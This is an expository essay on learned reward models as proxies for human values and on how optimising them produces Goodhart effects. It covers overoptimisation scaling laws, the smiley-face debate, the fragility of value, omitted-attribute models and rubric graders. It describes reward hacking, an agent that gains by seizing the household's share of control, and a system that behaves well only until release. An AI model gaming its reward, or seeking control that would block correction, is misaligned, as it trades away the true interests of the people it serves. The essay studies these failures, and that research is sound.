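# Learned utility functions as proxies for human values, and whether they can withstand optimisation

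## Utility functions, learned proxies and optimisation pressure

A utility function assigns a number to every option, with higher numbers for better options. A computer can use one to choose well by generating candidate answers, images or plans, scoring each one and keeping the best. Nobody knows how to write down such a function for most of what people value, so engineers learn one. They collect human judgements on a limited sample of options, train a neural network to reproduce those judgements, and search for options that the network scores highly. It is an open question when the options this search selects are good by the standard people had in mind.

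The true utility, V, is how good an option really is by that standard. The proxy, U, is the learned function that the search maximises in place of V. The error, X = U − V, is the difference between them for a given option. The letters U and V come from *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment. The article's main point is that a search for high U tends to find options where U is higher than V. This happens because U = V + X, so an option can reach the top of the ranking through a large V or a large X, and the score alone does not show which.

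### Training a reward model

In practice U is usually a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual construction, in which engineers replace the final output layer of a pretrained language model with a new one that produces a score. Engineers train the model on comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an ideal one.

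One example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. A user asked for the name of South Africa's president. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred the second answer. The label records that choice but not the reason for it, which might have been accuracy, length or the cautious tone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says more generally that a reward model has to infer a scalar explanation from many such comparisons.

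The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, it sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U(A) − U(B))))

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Training adjusts the network's weights to maximise the average log probability that this formula assigns to the choices people made. This amounts to logistic regression on score differences.

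The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change any predicted choice. A raw score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and X has a definite value only after someone has put U and V on a common scale. The formula also assumes that a preference depends on the quality of each item separately and not on any interaction between them, which may not be true of real choices. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that this assumption lets a reward model score a candidate on its own, which is convenient for a search.

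The comparisons cover a tiny part of what a language model could write. They normally pair outputs from the model that the engineers intend to improve. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes much of the later trouble to the model moving away from the outputs U was trained on as its score improves, so that the data covers its new outputs less well.

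### Two gaps between human values and the score

People's judgements can fail to reflect their values. A labeller in a hurry may choose an answer because it sounds right, and in one well-known case a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as though it was grasping a ball. The reward model can also predict those judgements wrongly, because it was trained on a small sample, because it learned a pattern that fits the labels but isn't the reason people chose them, or because a response is unlike anything in the data.

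More comparisons of the same kind help with the second gap but do little for the first. Arbital uses T for the formal target that the system is instructed to learn. Better learning brings U closer to T but doesn't change the distance between T and V. The article's example is a target defined by what human brains maximally want. An AI that knew the brain perfectly would have no doubt about T, and might conclude that it should supply heroin.

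To measure how V changes under optimisation, researchers need the true value of many optimised outputs, and collecting that many human ratings costs too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a gold reward model, a stronger scorer that stands in for V. It had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxies, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised against a proxy and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score.

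Such an experiment can measure only the second gap, between judgements and the model of them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatch between labels and human intent lies outside their setup. A proxy that matched the gold model perfectly would show no error but would still carry every mistake the original labellers made. The gold model and the proxies also share an architecture, so they may share blind spots. Together with the perfectly consistent labels, this probably makes the proxy's task easier than it would be with real people.

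### Three ways of applying pressure

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects for high U. In best-of-n, the simplest such process, a language model (the reference policy) produces n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest U. Increasing n increases the pressure without changing the language model's weights.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the standard measure of how far optimisation has moved the outputs from where they started. If π(y) is the probability of output y after optimisation and π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference policy, the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over outputs drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as π gives more probability to outputs the reference policy rarely produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

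For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the original distribution is log n − (n−1)/n. If we rank all possible outputs by U and give each a position u between 0 and 1, a single draw is uniformly distributed on that interval. The best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density over best-of-n draws gives the formula. The divergence is 0.64 nats at n = 4, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and about 10 at n = 60,000, so it grows slowly compared with the number of samples.

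Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, although Gao and colleagues, like many others, treat it as exact. The derivation above in effect assumes that no two draws are the same. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value rises without limit as n grows. The bound is close when each output is so rare that n draws hardly ever repeat one, which is usually the case for long texts.

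Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Starting from the reference policy, an algorithm repeatedly samples responses, scores them with U and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Direct human rating could not keep up with the volume of samples, which is why a learned U is there in the first place. The usual objective is

expected U − τ · KL(π, π_ref)

where τ sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. The exact solution multiplies each output's original probability by e^(U(y)/τ) and rescales. As τ shrinks, the policy concentrates on whatever output has the highest U among those the reference policy could produce at all. In practice engineers only approximate this solution, and they can also raise the pressure by training for longer. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses up far more KL divergence than best-of-n for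 a similar gain in score, so a given number of nats does not mean the same amount of pressure under both methods.

Gradient ascent on inputs changes the option itself while the reward model's weights stay fixed. A program computes how a small change in each number in the input, such as each pixel of an image, would change U, moves all the numbers a little in the direction that raises U, and repeats. The number of steps measures the pressure. Without an added constraint, nothing keeps the result near the reference policy, and the procedure can arrive at inputs that no sensible generator would produce. Arbital warns that ascent on an imperfect estimate of value follows and amplifies the estimate's upward errors. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier, usually come from the same kind of procedure.

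### Goodhart's law

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this can happen.

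- Regressional: U equals V plus noise, so picking the highest U also picks for lucky noise.
- Extremal: the search reaches options so unusual that the relation between U and V in the ordinary range no longer holds, as when longer answers are better up to a page and the search produces ten.
- Causal: someone raises a quantity that merely went along with V, for instance by padding an answer because informative answers tend to be long.
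- Adversarial: another agent with goals of its own exploits the measure, like the aspiring basketball players in Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, who lie about their height.

Garrabrant regards the regressional kind as by far the most benign and also the hardest to avoid. If the noise is similar for every option and well behaved (for example, if both the noise and V are normally distributed), the option with the highest U is still the best choice, although its V can be expected to fall short of its score. When the noise differs between options, the highest-scoring option can be a bad choice. Arbital describes ten options, five worth 10 each with estimates that have a standard deviation of 2, and five worth −20 each with estimates that have a standard deviation of 100. Every estimate is unbiased, but choosing the highest one picks a bad option roughly nine times in ten, because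 the errors on the bad options are large enough that at least one of them usually scores above all the good ones.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether the regressional case belongs under Goodhart's name, because the original law was about something else and a definition wide enough to include this case becomes very broad. The objection has some merit, since Gao and colleagues show that with normal V and independent normal or tightly bounded noise, expected V keeps rising with U. They saw it rise and then fall, so something besides the regressional effect had to be involved, and they expect that it was mainly the extremal effect. They did not expect adversarial failures, because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

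### An example with three outputs

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which a model can produce three outputs for a prompt. Outputs A and B each have probability 0.49, and C has probability 0.02. Their true values are 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. The proxy U mixes true value with a spurious feature that is strong in C, and it scores A at 0.62, B at 0.48 and C at 0.64. C therefore has the highest U even though it is the worst output.

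Gans applies the example to reinforcement learning. With no optimisation the expected true value is 0.743. As the penalty τ goes to zero, the policy puts all its weight on C and the expected true value falls to 0.4.

Best-of-n covers the cases in between. It returns B only if all n draws are B, which has probability 0.49^n. It returns C if at least one draw is C, which has probability 1 − 0.98^n. Otherwise it returns A.

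| n | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Expected U | Expected V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.865 | 0.058 | 0.078 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 0.724 | 0.000 | 0.276 | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 100 | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.867 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

At first, selection helps by replacing B with A, and expected V is highest at four draws. Beyond that, each extra draw mainly adds another chance of finding C, and from 19 draws upwards expected V is lower than with a single draw. Expected U rises throughout. Overoptimisation is the regime in which U keeps rising while V falls, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports this pattern across alignment methods and model sizes.

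The failure is closest to the extremal kind. Options with extreme scores are rare under the reference policy, so they can be bad even though U and V are positively correlated overall, as they are in this example. Ordinary test results would also look reassuring. If a tester draws pairs of outputs from the model and sets aside the ties, U ranks 92% of the remaining pairs correctly. Every mistake involves C, which would be paired with a different output in only about four of a hundred random pairs, including ties.

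## Whether a nearly correct model of human values is good enough

The idea of learning U from examples and then building a powerful optimiser around it is older than reward models. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed, in an article called *Super-Intelligent Machines*, that engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into far more intelligent machines as their basic values. The more intelligent machines would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were unhappy. The recogniser is a U, and the superintelligent machine is the optimiser.

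### The smiley-face exchange

Eliezer Yudkowsky used the plan as an example of technical failure in a 2006 draft of a book chapter. He asked whether the trained recogniser would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling person. If so, he suggested, a superintelligence that used the recogniser as its values might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that even simple neural networks can learn to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. He also argued that the scenario contradicts itself, because it needs a machine intelligent enough to control a galaxy yet so unintelligent that it confuses a smiley with a face. He had written in an earlier email that engineers will be able to build recognisers more accurate than people by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, and that Yudkowsky shouldn't assume a poor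 implementation.

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that greater intelligence doesn't help, because the machine does not inspect its code and reject it if the code does the wrong thing. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote. While the machine is weak, it can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody labels one as a non-smile. Once it can make them, the vast number of objects that the recogniser scores as smiles far outweighs a few frowning programmers.

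Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails, because a machine can tell two things apart and still give them the same score. A chess program can distinguish a win in 20 moves from a win in 80 and count both as one point. His claim about accuracy is harder to dismiss. If engineers include correctly labelled smiley faces in the training data, the recogniser will probably give them a low score, preventing this particular disaster.

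In a later essay, *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky argues that such repairs are never enough. Suppose the training data contain smiles labelled positive, and frowns, cats, boats and a car labelled negative. The machine later encounters galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smiley faces. A rule that counts the molecular faces as smiles and a rule that doesn't both fit all the training labels. Which one the machine learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning how it generalises when the data fit several rules. Adding molecular smiley faces to the data rules out only one of very many bad generalisations. The essay's next example of one is a tiny agent with a happiness counter set to an enormous number.

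Yudkowsky also objects that a machine whose recogniser picked out exactly the expressions people call smiles could still wire human faces into permanent smiles. Better learning does not narrow this gap between T and V. In Hibbard's revised proposal of 2004, the recogniser would keep learning from the agreement of the people it currently recognised. Yudkowsky replied that the machine might then mass-produce whatever its concepts classed as programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

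### The fragility argument

Yudkowsky later made the general claim that human value is fragile, so that leaving out a single component can ruin the result. This argument can also be applied to a learned value model.

1. The learned U differs from V for some options.
2. The agent looks for the option with the highest U among everything it can bring about.
3. The error is large at that option.
4. Little true value survives an error of that kind.

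The conclusion depends on all four. In Gans's example, a large error led the search to the worst output, but that output was still worth 0.4, compared with 0.9 for the best, so the loss was real but not catastrophic.

Hardly anyone disputes that U will contain errors. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts, which routinely leave things out because their drafters fail to foresee every circumstance that matters, and concludes that designers should plan for a permanent gap between the reward and what people want. Learning from examples avoids the drafting, but there are too many possible classifications for any realistic set of labels to single one out. For example, a black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, and the number of ways to divide those images into smiles and non-smiles is 2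 raised to that number.

But Yudkowsky concluded too much from counting, which by itself would make all learning look hopeless. He ridiculed the idea of making a chess player by running a neural network over winning and losing sequences of moves. In 2016 DeepMind reported that AlphaGo's policy network, choosing Go moves without look-ahead, had won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program. The inductive bias of neural networks evidently suits some difficult concepts very well. But AlphaGo's network improved by playing against itself, with an exact record of who won each game, so it received correct labels for the positions its own play led to. Hibbard's machine would have no such record for human happiness.

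Designers can choose whether an agent searches for the highest U. A best-of-four system stops after four draws, and a quantiliser picks at random from a top fraction of the options instead of taking the best one. The argument therefore applies only when the value model is used to search for the highest U. It also assumes that "everything it can bring about" covers a wide range, since a search confined to options like those in the training data will seldom find a molecular smiley face.

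### Faces

Most of the dispute since then has been over how large a trained network's errors are likely to be. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, accepts that the values a network learns will differ from human values, but argues that the difference may well be small enough. Yudkowsky's examples of fragility involve omitting a value entirely. If a utility function lacks any preference against boredom, for instance, the future that scores highest may be one perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace answers that human faces could be called fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face, yet networks trained on photographs don't leave out the nose. Almost none of the artificial faces on the website This Person Does Not Exist are badly malformed, although she once saw one made of neon green goo.

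She thinks people omit boredom because they are writing down values from memory. People also learn their values partly from examples, so a trained system might differ from a person about as much as two people differ from each other, and more data should reduce the difference. She says she can't describe a slight difference in utility functions that would be a disaster. She sets aside the danger that training might produce a system with quite different goals that behaves well only until its release, in which case d could be any size.

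Critics of the analogy reply that producing faces and maximising a face score are different operations. The website uses StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network. Its generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, its discriminator scores how real an image looks, and the two are trained against each other. The website runs only the trained generator, with fresh random numbers each time, to draw typical faces. Maximising a learned U is more like fixing the discriminator's weights and searching all possible images for the one with the highest score. A network can be accurate on every normal photograph and still give its highest score to an image that resembles no photograph.

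The StyleGAN result that came out of this debate supports Grace only about typical images. Setting every random input of a later version, StyleGAN2-ADA, to zero gives the most probable single input, and the resulting image is an ordinary face. This test doesn't use the discriminator. Some critics predicted that the image with the highest discriminator score would look monstrous, but they had not searched for that image.

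Researchers have run similar searches on image classifiers. When they use unconstrained gradient ascent on the pixels to make chosen units in the network respond as strongly as possible, they usually get noise and meaningless fine patterns. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) describes the same problem in searches for an image whose internal representation matches a given target. The representation often matches nearly perfectly numerically, but the picture is degenerate. But the paper's main finding is that more careful optimisation can produce good images from such a network, even though nobody trained it to generate anything.

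That finding seems to me to partly support both sides. The networks had captured the essentials, since a careful search could recover them, but a plain search for the highest score still missed them. So the size of the error at the maximum depends on the search as well as the network.

Image generators in practical use combine a score with a model of what images normally look like, which keeps the results realistic. This preference for the typical loses little with faces, because good faces are typical faces. A planner could be restricted in the same way, but the best available plan or future may be quite unlike anything in the data, so a restriction strong enough to exclude bad surprises could exclude it as well.

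### What "close" means

Grace's d requires a way to measure how far apart two value systems are. There are many such measures, and two functions that are close by one may be far apart by another. A person might regard two futures as nearly the same while a network represents them very differently, or the other way round. The distance could also be the average error on a set of test questions or the largest error over all options, and the largest error may be huge when the average is tiny.

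A small piece of calculus shows how much the choice matters. Let w* be the state of the world where V is highest. Near that point V is approximately

V(w) ≈ V(w*) − ½ (λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + …)

where d₁, d₂ and so on are the distances moved from w* in different directions, and each λ measures how sharply V curves downwards in its direction. In technical terms, the λs are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, with their signs reversed. Suppose there are two directions, with λ₁ = 100 and λ₂ = 0.01. If the maximum of U lies one unit from w* in the steep direction, the loss is 50. One unit in the flat direction costs 0.005. Physical or legal limits that prevent movement in the steep direction would make even a careless U fairly safe.

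The ranking of the two directions reverses if we measure the error in U by its slope instead of by how far its maximum has moved. Suppose U equals V plus a small tilt of size g in one direction. The maximum then moves by g/λ and the loss is g²/(2λ). A tilt of 1 produces a loss of 0.005 in the steep direction and 50 in the flat one, because there is too little curvature in the flat direction to stop the agent from going very far. Both calculations are correct, so anyone who says that a value model is "nearly right" has to specify whether they mean that the slope error is small or that the maximum has barely moved.

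The approximation holds only near the best state, so it applies only to slightly wrong ideals. Molecular smiley faces are far from any state that people would choose, so the curvature of V around its maximum gives no information about them.

### Wrong weights

An example with a budget covers both slight and extreme errors. A household cares about several goods and asks an agent to divide its budget among them. The share spent on good j is f_j, the shares add up to 1, and the true utility is

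V = Σ c_j log f_j

where the weights c_j also add up to 1. The logarithm means that each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before, and that having none of a good is infinitely bad. Setting the gain from one more penny equal across all goods gives f_j = c_j, so the best plan spends in proportion to the weights.

The agent has only estimated weights ĉ_j. It maximises U = Σ ĉ_j log f_j, and by the same reasoning it spends f_j = ĉ_j. The loss is the difference between the best V and the V that results:

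loss = Σ c_j log c_j − Σ c_j log ĉ_j = Σ c_j log(c_j/ĉ_j)

This is again the KL divergence, of the true weights from the estimated ones. The table below shows the losses for two goods of equal true weight. The last column converts each loss into the share of its budget that a household with correct weights would have to give up to be equally badly off.

| Estimated weights | Loss in V | Equivalent share of budget |
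|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.51 | 40% |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.61 | 80% |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 2.76 | 94% |
| 1 and 0 | no limit | all of it |

For small mistakes, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the agent can be somewhat wrong and lose almost nothing. This supports Grace on the kind of difference she had in mind, such as valuing satisfaction a little too much relative to joy. Yudkowsky is right about the other end of the table, where a weight of exactly zero on one good destroys all the value, even though the agent values the other good correctly.

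The same absolute error also does more harm when the good has a small weight. Estimating weights of 0.5 and 0.5 as 0.51 and 0.49 lowers utility by 0.0002. Estimating 0.98 and 0.02 as 0.99 and 0.01 lowers it by about twenty times as much, because the agent halves its spending on something the household can't do without.

Overestimates are much less dangerous. An agent that gives equal weight to all k goods never loses more than log k, whatever the true weights are, so with two goods the worst possible loss is about 0.69. Someone unsure of the weights could therefore do tolerably well by giving a fair share to everything that might matter, but this doesn't protect any good they fail to list.

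Simulations of this model with random weights gave similar results. When estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about three, the budget with the highest U was still the best choice on average. When they were typically wrong by a factor of about twenty, true utility rose up to roughly the 95th percentile of U, then dropped sharply among the highest-scoring budgets.

### Omitted values

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when an AI's objective omits something people value. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates reward design to a similar problem that economists have long known, the principal–agent problem. In that problem, someone sets incentives for an agent whose actions they can observe only imperfectly, and the agent improves the measured results at the expense of the unmeasured ones.

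In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, true utility rises with each of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes. Their example is a website that recommends content, whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility, V, is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The first two are easier to measure, so the designers include only those in the proxy, U.

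Suppose the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, which uses all the resources. V is then 16 and U is 2. As the agent shifts resources towards the measured attributes, V rises until all four attributes equal 5, where it peaks at 20. If the agent continues until diversity and well-being reach their minimum, assumed here to be zero, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each. U and V are then both 14.1, which leaves V lower than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that V rose and then fell in the same way whichever pair of attributes the proxy included.

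They prove that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it further and spend the freed resources on an attribute that U includes. This outcome need not be terrible. In the example above, the household of website users still has a V of 14.1.

Their main theorem gives a condition under which optimising any fixed incomplete proxy will push V below any chosen level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every level of V, the set of states that the resources allow and that are at least that good is closed and bounded. Roughly, this rules out cases in which abundance of one thing can make up for unlimited losses of another. By the same theorem, if the condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy that an agent can push as high as possible while V keeps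 returning to an acceptable level.

The household budget satisfies the condition if each attribute is the logarithm of a good's share. The share spent on an omitted good can approach zero, so its logarithm and V can both fall without limit. If a rule guaranteed every good 1% of the budget, the loss in the two-good case would be at most 1.61. The conclusion that omission is ruinous therefore depends on the omitted attributes having no lower bound.

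The theorem covers proxies that ignore an attribute completely. It doesn't cover a proxy that includes every attribute but gives them the wrong weights, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest proxies that refer to the full state as one way to avoid the problem. A neural network trained on whole images or texts can in principle respond to everything in them, which is presumably why its mistakes look so different from the omission of an attribute.

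Even so, a network can miss a consideration that never affected its training labels. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, an American patient with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long public dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody in them was on life support and the considerations that made her case hard did not affect the labels. The same goes for a value that every option in the training data satisfies. If all the answers that people compared left the air breathable, the comparisons contain no evidence that breathable air matters. Grace's faces are a favourable case because the training photographs are full of noses, so a generator that left them out would fail during training.

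### What happens after the mistake

All of this assumes that the agent alone decides how the world turns out. Fragility is how much the final outcome changes when the agent's values change slightly, and that depends on everything that happens in between. The same faulty U may do great harm in a machine that takes control quickly but little in one of many systems that people can retrain. Two people can therefore agree on the distance between U and V but disagree about whether value is fragile, because one expects a sudden takeover and the other expects years of gradual correction.

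In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person who gives the agent an incomplete proxy and never changes it ends up worse off. If the person instead changes the proxy at regular intervals, in response to how resources are currently divided, they gain utility even under adversarial assumptions, although each new proxy is also incomplete.

In the budget example, dividing control of the money can greatly reduce the household's loss. The agent with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 causes a loss equivalent to 80% of the budget when it decides how to spend everything. If it controls only half the money and the household spends the other half, the agent puts all its money into the first good, the household puts all of its own into the second, and the result is the ideal even split. If the agent controls four fifths, the split is 0.8 to 0.2 and the loss is equivalent to 20% of the budget. This assumes that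 the household notices the imbalance and keeps its share of the money, but the agent would do better by its own U if it controlled that share too.

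## What happens when learned reward models are optimised hard

The harm done by an error in U depends partly on how fast the error grows as a search reaches higher scores. Gao and colleagues measured this growth for language models in their gold-model experiment, where the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

### The fitted curves

They measured distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. They set the scale so that the starting model's average gold score was 0 and the variance of gold scores was 1. One formula then fitted the best-of-n results and another fitted the reinforcement learning results:

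best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The values of α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. In the best-of-n formula, α is the rate at which the gold score first rises with distance, and β determines how quickly that rate falls as distance grows. In the reinforcement learning formula, α is the gold score at d = 1, and the average gain per unit of distance falls by β each time d grows by a factor of e (about 2.7).

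Calculus gives the peak of each curve. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), and returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

Best-of-n is a mild test of a reward model because the number of draws it needs grows exponentially with the KL divergence. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration, the gain peaks at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws. Going on to 60,000 draws loses only 7% of that gain, and losing all of it would take about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, since each training step starts from the policy that the previous step produced.

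Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws. The formula still predicted the gold scores well when they then tested it with up to 60,000 draws. They chose the reinforcement learning formula because it fitted better than several alternatives. They say it probably fails close to the starting model, where it implies an infinite slope.

Proxy scores grew roughly linearly with d. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed the difference between that line's slope and α to the regressional effect, the usual loss from selecting partly for noise. They attributed β mostly to the extremal effect.

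The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train a language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao's reinforcement learning formula to their results, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic function of the KL divergence.

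### Model size and data

With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. Under reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every reward model, so larger models did better only because their β was smaller. A smaller β makes the peak higher and moves it further out, but the fitted curve eventually turns down for any β above zero.

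Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one didn't exploit the reward model's mistakes much sooner. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend in any of these results. Adding an explicit KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It acted like early stopping, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

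More data helped only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, below which reward models of every size did little better than chance. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on held-out comparisons, and training on 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 reduced the loss only to 0.684 and left the gold score unchanged, while training on 8,000 different comparisons reduced the loss to 0.655. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula linking the amount of data to α and β.

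*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a scaling law for the gain itself. If the true values of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, two limits apply to any policy.

1. A policy within K nats of the reference policy can gain at most σ√(2K), even with perfect knowledge of V.
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which only a fraction p are suitable answers to a given prompt. The data say nothing about the rest, and the best of m normal draws lies on average no more than σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The gain is therefore at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

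The smaller limit applies, so moving much further than log(pM) nats from the reference policy brings no benefit. The first limit also helps explain the linear term in Gao's formulas, because it lets the gain grow at most in proportion to d.

To test the effect of data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to distinguish the two formulas, though the larger proxies favoured √(log M). The returns to data are small under either formula; increasing M from 600 to 300,000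 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

### Model judges

Gao's proxies were reward models of the usual kind. Engineers still use such models, which still learn odd rules. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Work published in 2026 also trains policies against several other kinds of learned scorer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* covers language models that judge responses in place of human labellers, and graders that mark a response against a written rubric. Robotics researchers use reward models that score video. Programs that check answers, such as unit tests, serve as rewards in mathematics and coding, but they are usually not learned. These papers show what researchers use, which may differ from what the largest companies use on their own models.

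The obvious way to choose between reward models is by their accuracy on held-out comparisons. Gao and colleagues guessed that two reward models with the same held-out loss would withstand optimisation equally well, and found weak evidence for this. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it produced.

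Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found cases where the ranking reverses. A generative reward model reads two responses and writes a verdict on which is better. They trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. They used its verdicts to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. A policy then wrote two new stories for each prompt, a small judge picked one, and training made the policy more likely to produce the winner.

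On stories written by people, reasoning judges of every size agreed with the gold judge more often than answer-only judges did. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak gold rating, measured as an Elo score from head-to-head comparisons. With judge and policy both at 4 billion parameters, the answer-only judge's policy peaked at 961, while the reasoning judge's policy peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, a drop of that size means the policy at its peak would win about 85% of comparisons with its later self. By step 460, a policy trained with a reasoning judge that had never been trained on story comparisons was rated 542, higher than the 501.

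The result doesn't show that reasoning makes judges easier to exploit, because Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, and the method may be responsible. The gold judge was also an answer-only model, so its ratings may have favoured policies trained with such judges. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. But when only reasoning judges are compared, partly trained ones sometimes produced better policies than later, more accurate versions. Size was a more dependable advantage, since larger answer-only judges kept improving a 4-billion-parameter policy even when they were bigger than it.

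### Rubric graders

A rubric lists criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. A language model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this a standard way to train language models on tasks without checkable answers. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on different medical and science questions. GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that served as the gold judge, both graded its answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per word as GPT-4o mini, which is why engineers train against a cheaper grader.

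In the medical run with the largest model, both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The table below gives the gold scores (%) for all three model sizes.

| Parameters | Medical, peak | Medical, average of steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, average of steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
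| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

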